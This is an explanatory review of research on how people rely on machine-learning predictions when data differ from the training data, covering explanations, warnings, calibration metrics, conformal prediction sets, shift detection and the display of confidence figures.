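Some of the groups could also use interactive explanations. In the recidivism tasks, they could use sliders and menus to change details such as a defendant's age and see whether the prediction changed. In principle, this might have revealed that a model handled young defendants badly. In the profession task, they could delete words from the biography.

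Liu and colleagues found that people with interactive explanations agreed with wrong predictions about as often as people with fixed ones. In the pretrial task, the group that had the interactive tools throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often, although not significantly more than the group with fixed explanations. Participants in both recidivism tasks still found the help more useful when it was interactive. In the pretrial task, the tools also seem to have drawn attention to the wrong factors. People who used them were more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their decisions, and less likely to name prior convictions, which were more closely related to the outcome.

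A pilot study with 15 people suggests why explanations may not help. Participants tended to reject a prediction when the explanation clashed with their intuition. One asked why the model treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would comply with the terms of release. The researchers suggest that defendants facing serious consequences may take more care to comply. Surprising reasons can be sound, so users who reject them will not necessarily be rejecting wrong predictions.

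The experiment probably understates the danger of complacency in real use, because half of each participant's cases were unfamiliar and a typical session lasted about nine minutes.

### Knowing that the cases have changed

Participants in that experiment had no indication that some cases were unfamiliar. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied reliance under covariate shift, where only the inputs change. According to Liu and colleagues, participants in this study knew about the shift. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, report that these participants nevertheless relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse.

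This makes sense if the unfamiliar cases were also harder for people, though Lai and colleagues call it surprising. Someone who has no idea of the answer has more reason to accept advice, even from a source they have learned to doubt. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that people in their profession task turned to the model on short biographies because the text gave them too little information. It is uncertain whether this also explains Chiang and Yin's result. If it does, telling the letting agent that the software has seen few large flats may not be enough, because she may still have no better figure to use.

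### Flats that look odd to anyone

Perhaps people would do better when a case is plainly strange, unlike that of a 22-year-old defendant. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the selling prices of 12 flats in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. The first ten flats were ordinary, but the last two had unusual combinations of features, such as three bathrooms in 726 square feet (about 67 square metres). The model was a linear formula, which adds the same amount for an extra bathroom however small the flat is, so it can badly overprice a small flat with three bathrooms.

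The researchers tested whether a transparent model would make such errors easier to catch. Across four experiments with 3,800 people, everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted prices. The model appeared to use two of the facts for some people and all eight for others. Some people could see the formula, while others saw only its result. Because the predictions were identical, any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

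In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw a two-feature formula were better at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not follow those predictions significantly more closely on the ordinary flats, where doing so would have helped. On the two unusual flats, people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model's large errors than people who saw only its prediction. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, had similar results.

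The third experiment did not. This time participants estimated each price themselves before seeing the model's prediction, and then revised their estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model, using a quantity called the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate)

The result is 0 if a person ignores the model and 1 if they adopt its prediction. In this experiment, people who saw the formula were no longer detectably worse at correcting the model's errors on the unusual flats.

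Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate. Those who understood the formula would have guessed a high price for the odd flats, and may then have stayed close to it. In the third experiment, they could see their own first estimate instead. The other possible reason is that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange combination of features. In the third experiment, they had considered the flat before the model appeared.

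In the fourth experiment, participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, and some saw a message pointing out that the odd flats might be outliers. People who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the errors, but only when they didn't get the message. This fits the idea that the formula had distracted them, since guessing the prediction couldn't have affected their estimates this time. The researchers then reanalysed the first two experiments and found that people who saw the formula with all eight features, the most crowded display, gave less accurate estimates than the other groups. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments themselves.

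These results show that people can miss something odd on the screen in front of them, and that an explanation of the model can make this more likely. The results compare ways of presenting a model, so they do not mean that people who did not see the formula, or those who saw the message, fully corrected the errors.

### Making the same correction everywhere

Users who notice that a case is unusual still have to decide how far to depart from the prediction. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports an online experiment on this decision. Ideally, people would adjust predictions slightly for familiar cases and more for cases unlike the training data. Participants who saw both kinds of case made adjustments that were too similar across the two. Their estimates were 143 to 176 per cent further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind.

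In the rent example, the software's estimates are about right for ordinary flats but 1,170 too high for the 250-square-metre flat. An agent who priced only flats of that size could learn to subtract about 1,170 each time. If instead she prices both kinds and has a vague sense that the estimates are too high, she might subtract 400 from all of them. Her rents for ordinary flats would then be about 400 too low, and her rent for the large flat would still be 770 too high.

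Real users nearly always face a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases, so an experiment that shows people only unfamiliar ones may overstate how well they would correct a model at work. When the researchers added a warning that a case had unusual feature values, participants' estimates moved 35 per cent closer to the best possible prediction on average. This is consistent with the effect of the outlier message in the New York experiment, where people could also see the features for themselves.

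*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes an online study in which potential users of health software said they found predictions with low confidence scores less trustworthy and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. Their answers do not show whether they would have recognised a wrong prediction.

### Practising on the model's mistakes

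Training might teach users to recognise errors without a warning on each case. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people, who tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A model gave them advice and highlighted the words that had influenced that advice. Before the main task, some participants practised on eight reviews. They judged whether the advice was correct, changed the highlighting where they thought it was wrong, and received feedback after each review.

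After the practice, participants relied on the model less, but they were no better at estimating how often it was right or at following its good advice and rejecting its bad advice. The researchers suggest that seeing the model's weaknesses early may have put people off it, and that some people overestimated their own ability.

The choice of practice cases offers a simpler explanation. The model was right on only four of the eight practice reviews but on 80 per cent of the reviews in the main task. Participants who became more sceptical drew a reasonable conclusion from unrepresentative cases. A letting agency could make the same mistake by training its staff only on the software's worst failures. Staff might then conclude that it is often wrong and reject its good predictions for ordinary flats.

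Another approach is to have people decide in advance which cases a model should handle. Lai and colleagues tried this with 240 online workers who acted as comment moderators. The workers searched for comments containing a particular word and looked at how the model classified them. If it seemed to do well, they could make the word a rule. The model would then flag comments containing that word whenever it judged them toxic, and its other predictions would have no effect.

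Some workers had a model trained on comments from the same community, and others had one trained on different data. With both models, the workers' keyword rules raised precision, the share of flagged comments that were toxic, above what the model achieved alone. So people with no special training could identify, at least roughly, where a model was more reliable. Combining the rules with the model trained on the community's own comments also did better than flagging every comment that contained one of the chosen words. Combining them with the model trained on different data did worse than flagging by those words alone.

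### Whether experts do better

Online workers have little experience with bail decisions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that judges might have performed differently with the same model. Knowledge of a subject seems to affect how people treat advice. In an earlier experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, Feng and Boyd-Graber found that quiz game novices trusted an AI system more than experts did when it displayed visual explanations.

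But greater expertise doesn't guarantee a better result. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied people judging whether tutors' responses were correct. Experts working with AI did not outperform the AI alone or experts alone, and neither of the two kinds of explanation tested significantly improved performance. The study did not test cases outside the AI's training data, where an expert's independent knowledge might help more.

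Experts in a subject may also know nothing about how the model was built. An experienced letting agent can say what a flat of 250 square metres should cost, but not whether the training data included any flats of that size. A statistician might ask about the training data at once but not know the going rate.

### Errors that users are in a position to notice

People can notice some failures without questioning a particular prediction. Lai and colleagues used a version of their model to report toxic comments in a Reddit community, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless ones. The University of Michigan Hospital similarly switched off its sepsis alert during the pandemic. Both models raised false alarms, each of which created work for somebody. If a model misses toxic comments or sick patients instead, users who look only at its alerts won't see the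 errors.

When a model gives a prediction for every case, users need some other clue that a prediction may be wrong. The classic example in research on human judgement is a model that predicts very well whether someone will go to the cinema in a given week. Anyone who learns that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the model's prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call this the broken leg problem. Their participants who saw a model with two features but had eight facts about each flat were in a similar position. A broken leg is an easy clue to use because it is unusual in everyday life and obviously affects the outcome.

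Many OOD cases contain no such clue. Defendants under 25 are common in criminal courts, and nothing in a defendant's profile could have shown that the researchers had left this age group out of the training data.

Users also need to know enough about the task to improve on the model's answer. For questions with two possible answers, simple arithmetic shows how much they need to know. Let p be the person's accuracy when working alone, q the model's accuracy, and d the share of cases on which they disagree. In each disagreement, exactly one of them is right, so the person is right in a share of disagreements equal to

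1/2 + (p − q) / (2d)

Suppose that people and the pretrial model disagreed on 30 of every 100 defendants. With the accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured, people would be right in about 11 of those 30 disagreements for familiar defendants and about 15 for young ones. They would do better to always defer to the model on familiar cases, while keeping their own answer on young defendants would be little better than tossing a coin. To beat the model, they would have to know in which disagreements they were likely to be right, and they saw nothing that would help them judge this.

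The letting agent has a better chance of catching the error with the 250-square-metre flat. She can see its size on the screen, and if she knows what similar flats rent for, she can tell that 4,150 is too much. If she has never let a flat that large, she may notice that it is unusual but still have no reason to choose 2,980 over the software's figure.

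## Checking that stated confidence still holds on new data

A low confidence figure next to the prediction of 4,150 could warn the letting agent even if she has no estimate of her own, but only if the software's confidence figures are lower in cases where its predictions are less accurate. Designers can test this before showing the figures to anyone, by comparing them with the software's accuracy on cases whose answers they already know.

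### Reliability tables and expected calibration error

The basic tool is a reliability table. Analysts sort predictions into bins by stated confidence, then compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, built one for an OpenAI model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. In August 2026 the model listed 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. The researchers dropped 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, and the model settled nine of the remaining 87.

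| Stated chance of success | Problems | Mean stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces such a table to one number:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

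Here the top row contributes 42/87 × 0.477, or 0.23, and the five rows add up to 0.513. The model's stated chances were about 51 percentage points too high on average. The selection of problems may explain part of this, because keeping only the most hopeful estimates means keeping many overestimates. Still, in a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71 per cent of the time. A mathematician could reasonably use these numbers to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed.

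Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions on cases like those in its training data, all with 90 per cent confidence, and 90 are correct. All the predictions fall in one bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.90 − 0.90| = 0. After a distribution shift, the classifier makes another 100 predictions with the same confidence, but only 60 are correct. The ECE is now |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30, and a user who expects 10 errors based on the stated confidence gets 40.

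A test that mixes familiar and shifted cases can hide poor calibration on the shifted ones. If 5 of every 100 test cases are shifted, overall accuracy is 88.5 per cent and the ECE is only 0.015. Designers therefore need a separate table for the shifted cases, with enough cases to limit the effect of chance. When the true accuracy is 90 per cent, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 3 percentage points in a bin of 100 cases and by more than 9 in a bin of 10.

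*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model can also get a perfect ECE without being informative. If 10 per cent of patients have an infection, a model that gives every patient a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help a doctor decide which patients to treat. Analysts therefore often report the Brier score too. In its simplest form, this is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 and lower scores are better. In the example above, the Brier score is 0.09 on familiar cases and 0.33 on shifted ones. Stating 50 per cent every time would score 0.25, so the classifier's confidence on the shifted cases is worse than no information. The same is true of the confidence stated for the conjectures, which scored 0.351.

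### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar cases

Most classifiers based on neural networks calculate their percentages with a formula called softmax. The network gives each possible label a score, and the formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

share of label k = e^(score of k) / Σ e^(score of each label)

Suppose the agency has software that labels photographs as kitchen, bathroom or bedroom. For one photograph the scores are 4, 1 and 0, so "kitchen" gets about 94 per cent. If the photograph actually shows a garage, the three percentages still add up to 100, because the software has no option for "none of these". Even if all three scores were 10 lower, "kitchen" would still get about 94 per cent, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores.

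Networks built from ReLU units, a common type, can become more confident as inputs get further from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged, so the network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula in each. An input that moves away from the data in a straight line eventually enters a region that goes on forever. There, the labels' scores usually grow at different constant rates, so the gap between them grows without limit. If two labels have scores of 2 and 1, the network gives the leading label 73 per cent confidence. Five times as far out, at scores of 10 and 5, it gives that label more than 99 per cent.

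The proof holds for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network, but it requires inputs that can grow without limit. The size of a flat can in principle do so, but the theorem does not directly apply to photographs because pixel brightness has a maximum. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks, an older design, instead spread their confidence almost evenly over the labels when far from their data. They lowered ReLU networks' confidence on unrelated images by including noise images in training and penalising confident answers to them.

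### Recalibrating on old data

Developers often correct overconfidence after training with temperature scaling. They divide all the scores by a number T before applying softmax, and choose the T that best fits a set of held-out cases. With T = 2, the kitchen scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 94 to 74 per cent. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. But developers choose T on familiar cases and then apply it to every case, including unfamiliar ones such as the garage.

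A 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which became the main benchmark on the subject, tested how well stated confidence matches accuracy when new data differ from the training data. It covered images, text and records of clicks on advertisements, and applied up to 80 kinds of distortion to the images. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the data shifted further, whichever method the researchers used. Temperature scaling worked well on data like the training data and under small shifts, but its calibration error rose considerably under larger ones. On the advertising data, it gave worse Brier scores than no correction. With most methods, a classifier trained on handwritten digits also assigned high confidence to images that were not digits.

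The most robust method was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. Five networks gave most of the benefit, though ensembles also got worse as the new data differed more from the training data.

### What newer image models do

These results date from 2019, and newer image models can behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The recent models were underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2 against 81.8 per cent) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). On deliberately corrupted images, the recent models were less accurate but better calibrated.

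This happened because two errors partly cancelled out. Under shift, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90 per cent of familiar images, but its average confidence is only 80 per cent. On blurred images, its accuracy drops to 75 per cent and its confidence to 74 per cent, so the two nearly match. If a developer first corrects the confidence on familiar images to 90 per cent, the confidence on blurred images might be 84 per cent, which is 9 points too high. Hekler and colleagues found this effect in a recent model called EVA. Under the most severe corruptions, its ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without recalibration.

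Designers should not count on this helpful underconfidence. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to photographs of skin lesions, calibration again got worse as image corruption increased. They suggest that the advantage on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar images, which medical developers rarely have.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, looked for corrections that still work under realistic shifts, such as a new scanner or a different location. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles were better calibrated than single models. Calibration of single models also improved when the researchers added unrelated photographs of textures to the recalibration data,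 at about a tenth of its size. With these extra images, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shift. However, the images often made calibration worse on familiar cases, and they often did harm when used with ensembles. A designer who wants well-calibrated confidence on unusual cases may therefore have to accept worse calibration on ordinary ones.

Shift can also make a model underconfident. If spam rises from 10 to 35 per cent of messages but looks the same as before, a message that the model still gives a 50 per cent chance of being spam now has an 83 per cent chance. Developers can correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule once they know the new frequency. For other shifts, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Li and Yang in which recalibration with as few as 50 labelled cases recovered most of the lost calibration. This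 differs from ordinary temperature scaling mainly in that the cases come from the new distribution.

### What current language models do

Language models can state their confidence as a number when asked. Recent tests do not show that they are consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses 200 multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated by Brier score, at 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367, and its stated confidence clustered near 25 per cent or between 80 and 100 per cent.

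Models that state the same confidence can differ widely in accuracy. In a chart-reading quiz from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both stated an average confidence of 98 per cent, but GPT-5.6-sol answered 97 per cent of the questions correctly and Gemini-3.1-Pro only 84 per cent. Claude Fable 5 also answered 97 per cent correctly, with an average stated confidence of 89 per cent. Sánchez then tested six models on questions about financial documents. They answered 83 to 89 per cent correctly when given only the relevant documents, and 68 to 81 per cent when irrelevant documents were mixed in. Sánchez reports that in the mixed test the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. An audit found that some of the study's conclusions depend on the automatic grader, so small differences between the models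 mean little.

Training a model to state better probabilities helps, but the benefit only partly carries over to new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models' confidence on mathematics problems and then tested it on science and general-knowledge questions. Calibration improved on two of the three new sets, but clear errors remained, and the third was so different that the paper treats it separately. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that recalibration could backfire, as it did with EVA. One version of its method had a low calibration error on familiar data, but when the researchers moved it from one kind of mathematics problem to another, it did worse than the raw probabilities the model assigned to its own text. Another version did better than those raw probabilities even when the language of the questions changed, reducing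 the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.08. A test on familiar questions would not have revealed which version to choose.

### Building a set with guaranteed coverage

Software can show a prediction set instead of one label with a percentage. A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. The usual method is split conformal prediction, which needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). The steps below apply it to the room photographs, with a target of 90 per cent.

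1. The developer chooses a score that measures how badly a label fits a photograph. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for that label.
2. The developer collects a calibration set, say 99 labelled photographs that played no part in training, and calculates the score of the true label for each.
3. The developer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
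4. For a new photograph, the software lists every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15 per cent. If a photograph is rated 70 per cent kitchen, 25 per cent bathroom and 5 per cent bedroom, its set is "kitchen, bathroom".

The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Random draws from one population meet this condition. The score of the new photograph's true label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, which are within the threshold. This argument does not depend on how good the model is, although a poor model produces larger sets.

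Like calibration, this coverage is an average over all cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each input without assumptions about the distribution.

### How shift breaks the guarantee

The garage photograph is not exchangeable with the 99 photographs of kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms. The model gives "kitchen" 94 per cent and every other label less than 5 per cent, so the software would show a set containing only "kitchen". The set cannot contain the right answer because "garage" is not one of the labels.

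The same thing happens with ranges. If the agency uses the distance between predicted and actual rent as the score, the threshold for 95 per cent coverage is about 200. Conformal prediction therefore reproduces the software's original range, which still fails for the 250-square-metre flat.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) measured how much coverage prediction sets lose when images are corrupted. They built the sets for 95 per cent coverage using 25,000 clean ImageNet photographs, then tested them on corrupted versions of 25,000 others.

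| Test photographs | Model's top label is correct | Set contains the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82% | 96% |
| Fog | 72% | 94% |
| Defocus blur | 52% | 91% |
| Frost | 43% | 76% |
| Glass blur | 29% | 72% |

Coverage fell much less than accuracy because the sets grew. Among the harder photographs, the median set grew from 15 to 63 labels under glass blur. This growth is useful to a designer because it is visible before anyone knows the true labels. But the sets did not grow enough. Under glass blur, a user who relied on the 95 per cent figure would have seen more than five times as many misses as expected.

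### What the repairs need to know

Under covariate shift, when only the mix of inputs has changed, developers can give extra weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, just as they can with training cases. The 2019 paper on this method by Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas is among the few references in *Inductive Conformal Prediction* (2022), an introductory guide. Each calibration score gets the weight

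w(x) = (how common input x is among new cases) / (how common it was among old cases)

Suppose large flats make up a tenth of the calibration cases but half of the new ones. Each large flat in the calibration set then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each small flat gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56. The threshold rises until it covers enough of the errors on large flats.

Developers can estimate these weights without knowing any new outcomes, but they need a sample of new inputs that overlaps with the old ones. The old inputs include nothing like the 250-square-metre flat, so the formula divides by zero. Taken literally, the method then returns a range that includes every possible rent, which is valid but too wide for the agent to use in an advertisement.

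Online methods make no assumption about the kind of shift, but they need to learn the true answer after each case. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, use a rule of this kind:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (miss − target error rate)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the steps. With η = 0.05 and a target of 10 per cent, each miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success lowers it by 0.005, so the threshold holds steady when there is one miss for every nine successes. With these settings, the proven limit on the difference between the actual and target error rates falls from about 21 percentage points after 100 cases to about 2 after 1,000. The method therefore suits frequent decisions with quick feedback. It would do little for a college that waits years to see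 how applicants turn out, or for a type of flat that the agency prices only once a year.

Noorani and colleagues apply the rule to sets that a person and a model build together. The person proposes possible answers, and the model then removes some and adds others. The method uses one threshold for answers on the person's list and another for all other answers, so the designer can separately limit how often the model deletes a correct answer and how often it fails to add one that the person missed. For very noisy photographs, two-label sets from people contained the true label 80 per cent of the time. The joint sets contained it 90 per cent of the time and averaged 1.49 labels, compared with 1.65 for the model alone at about the same coverage.

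The online version also stayed close to its targets when the researchers changed the noise level or the way people's sets were formed, while results with fixed thresholds drifted away from them. The second change matters because people may propose different answers once they learn what the model is good at, which is a distribution shift. However, the researchers constructed the human sets from earlier annotations, lists of diagnoses or artificial noise. No one in these experiments worked with the model, so the results don't show whether people decide better when they see a prediction set.

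### Detecting a single unfamiliar case

All these repairs work better if the software can detect that something has changed. For a single case, the most direct check is its distance from the training data. The agency's software could compare 250 square metres with the largest flat in its records. With several inputs, checking each one separately would miss odd combinations, like the small three-bathroom flat in the New York experiment. The Mahalanobis distance can catch these because it accounts for how inputs normally vary together.

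For images and text, developers usually measure distance between the network's internal representations of the inputs. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023) note in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* that most such detectors rely on rules of thumb and offer few guarantees for subtle shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a method that corrects the confidence figure itself, using the distance to the nearest known cases. It helped considerably with mammograms, but it made results worse on some other tasks and had little effect on many.

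Analysts can also check whether several models disagree. Networks trained from different random starts tend to agree where the data determine the answer and may diverge elsewhere. But agreement does not prove that a case resembles the training data. If the analyst fitted five straight lines to different samples of the agency's flats, all five would predict about 4,150 for the large flat, because they share a wrong assumption.

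### Detecting a shift in a batch of cases

Analysts can compare a batch of new cases with the training data using a two-sample test, which estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both samples came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A third of the flats in the agency's training data are smaller than 60 square metres. If 60 per cent of this month's flats are that small, the largest gap is at least about 27 percentage points, which would be very unlikely by chance in a batch of 100. Analysts who test many inputs at once need stronger evidence for each, or some will appear to differ by chance.

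An image has thousands of inputs, so analysts have to summarise it before testing for a shift. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared several summaries under a range of artificial shifts and found that the existing classifier's output worked best overall. If the classifier used to label 30 per cent of photographs "kitchen" and now labels 50 per cent that way, analysts can tell that something has changed without knowing whether the labels are right. Any such summary can miss a shift that leaves it unchanged. A batch test will also miss a single flat of 250 square metres among 500 ordinary ones, so a designer needs to check individual inputs as well as batches.

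Ginsberg and colleagues developed a test more closely tied to the model's task. They train additional classifiers to match the original one on the old data while disagreeing with it as much as possible on the new batch. If these classifiers can disagree widely on the new cases without losing accuracy on the old ones, the old data do not determine the right answers for the new cases. In their experiments, this test detected shifts better than existing methods, especially with as few as ten new cases. They report that the test on classifier outputs needs about 200 cases.

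### When a shift does no harm

A detected shift may do little harm. It may be statistically significant but small, like many of the differences between the intensive-care collections. A model may also handle the new cases well because its assumptions happen to hold there. If rents rose by 15 per square metre at every size, the agency's line would be right about large flats even though it was fitted without any. Ginsberg and colleagues give the example of image networks designed to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. A change in where photographers place the object would register as a shift but do little damage.

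To test whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to distinguish new cases from old ones, then finding the true labels for the cases it most confidently identifies as new. If the original model does badly on those, the shift is probably harmful. Because these are the most unusual cases, the model may look worse on them than it is on the new batch as a whole. But when only a few cases can be labelled, this method selects the ones where a confidence figure is most likely to be wrong. For the agency, the actual rents of five flats above 200 square metres would probably be enough to show that a range of plus or minus 200 should not appear next to estimates for flats that large.

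## Choosing between a percentage, a range and a set of answers

Even when confidence figures remain accurate on new data, a designer has to choose how to show them. The letting software could print a percentage beside each predicted rent, a range around it, or a curve showing how likely each possible rent is. The software that labels room photographs could list several possible rooms instead of naming one.

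Asking users which display they prefer is a poor way to choose one, and experiments that record what people decide are more informative. Zhang and colleagues had people label corrupted photographs using one of three displays, then say what they would pay to use it again. The average answer was between $1.70 and $1.84 for every display, about twice the extra bonuses people had earned by using the displays.

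### A percentage beside each prediction

A percentage should help people follow a model when it is likely to be right and use their own judgement when it is not. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this with 72 online workers, who predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and the model's. Some were shown how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The model's confidence was well calibrated, and the researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50 and 100 per cent.

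Participants who saw the model's confidence figure followed the model much more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent. Those who did not see the figure followed the model about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern was the same when participants had to decide, without seeing the model's prediction, whether to hand over a case. Showing the figure therefore had the intended effect on reliance, but it did not significantly change the accuracy of people's final answers.

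People and the model found the same cases difficult, so showing the model's confidence could do little to improve people's accuracy. On their own, participants were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent, and people were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Suppose that on 100 low-confidence cases the model gets 55 right, people get 51 right, and the two disagree on 40. The model is then right in 22 of the disagreements and people in 18, so always switching to the model's answer would add only 4 correct answers compared with never switching. On 100 high-confidence cases, the model might get 95 right and people 85, with 14 disagreements, of which the model is right in 12. If seeing a high percentage persuades people to switch in 70 per cent of those disagreements instead of 50 per cent, they gain 2 correct answers.

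A low percentage is more useful to someone who knows something the model does not. The researchers tried to create this situation by training a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and telling participants that they had extra information. This made no significant difference to how often people followed the model. But leaving out marital status had lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point, so the extra fact gave people little advantage, much less than a letting agent has from knowing the market for very large flats.

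Other studies of percentages have had mixed results. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw an AI system's confidence over-relied on the system less but under-relied on it more, and their performance did not improve. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI help, and the system's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. The paper also cites Tschandl and colleagues, who found that AI advice improved diagnoses more when it came with confidence scores.

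### Percentages compared with a track record

Users often know a model's past accuracy as well as its confidence in the current prediction. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied how people combine the two. Their 1,224 participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model that stated its confidence in each prediction. That confidence was always between 50 and 80 per cent for some participants and between 80 and 100 per cent for others. The model's advertised accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent. After 20 cases, participants learned that the model had been right on either 55 or 95 per cent of them. Everyone then saw identical predictions for 20 more cases.

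The table shows how much each kind of information mattered in those last 20 cases. Each number is the difference between the high and low groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals vary.

| What differed between groups | Belief that the prediction was right | Switching to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence: 80–100% or 50–80% | 0.56 | no detectable effect |
| Advertised accuracy: 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
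| Observed accuracy: 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 |

When the model's stated confidence was higher, people thought its prediction was more likely to be right, but they were no more likely to adopt it. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also note that participants rated their belief on the same 0-to-1 scale as the model's confidence, so some may have simply given a number close to the one they saw, which would make the effect on belief partly an artefact of how the question was asked.

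The result seems to contradict the census experiment, where confidence clearly affected switching, but the difference may come from the design. Each person in the census experiment saw both high and low percentages and could compare them, while each person in the speed-dating experiment saw only high or only low ones, so the percentages gave them little reason to treat one case differently from another. The speed-dating result therefore doesn't show that people would ignore a sudden drop in confidence on an unusual case. It suggests that a good record can outweigh a low percentage, which is a concern when the record comes entirely from familiar cases.

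### When the percentage is wrong

Distribution shift often makes a model overconfident. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how people respond to an AI system's stated confidence. The 126 participants chose which of three cities a photograph showed, saw the system's suggestion and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The system's accuracy was 70 per cent for everyone, but its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group.

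| Average confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (right) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

So an error of 10 percentage points in the stated confidence removed over a third of the benefit. People with the overconfident system accepted more wrong suggestions, and people with the underconfident one rejected more right ones. Few of them noticed the problem. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident system realised it was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was appropriate.

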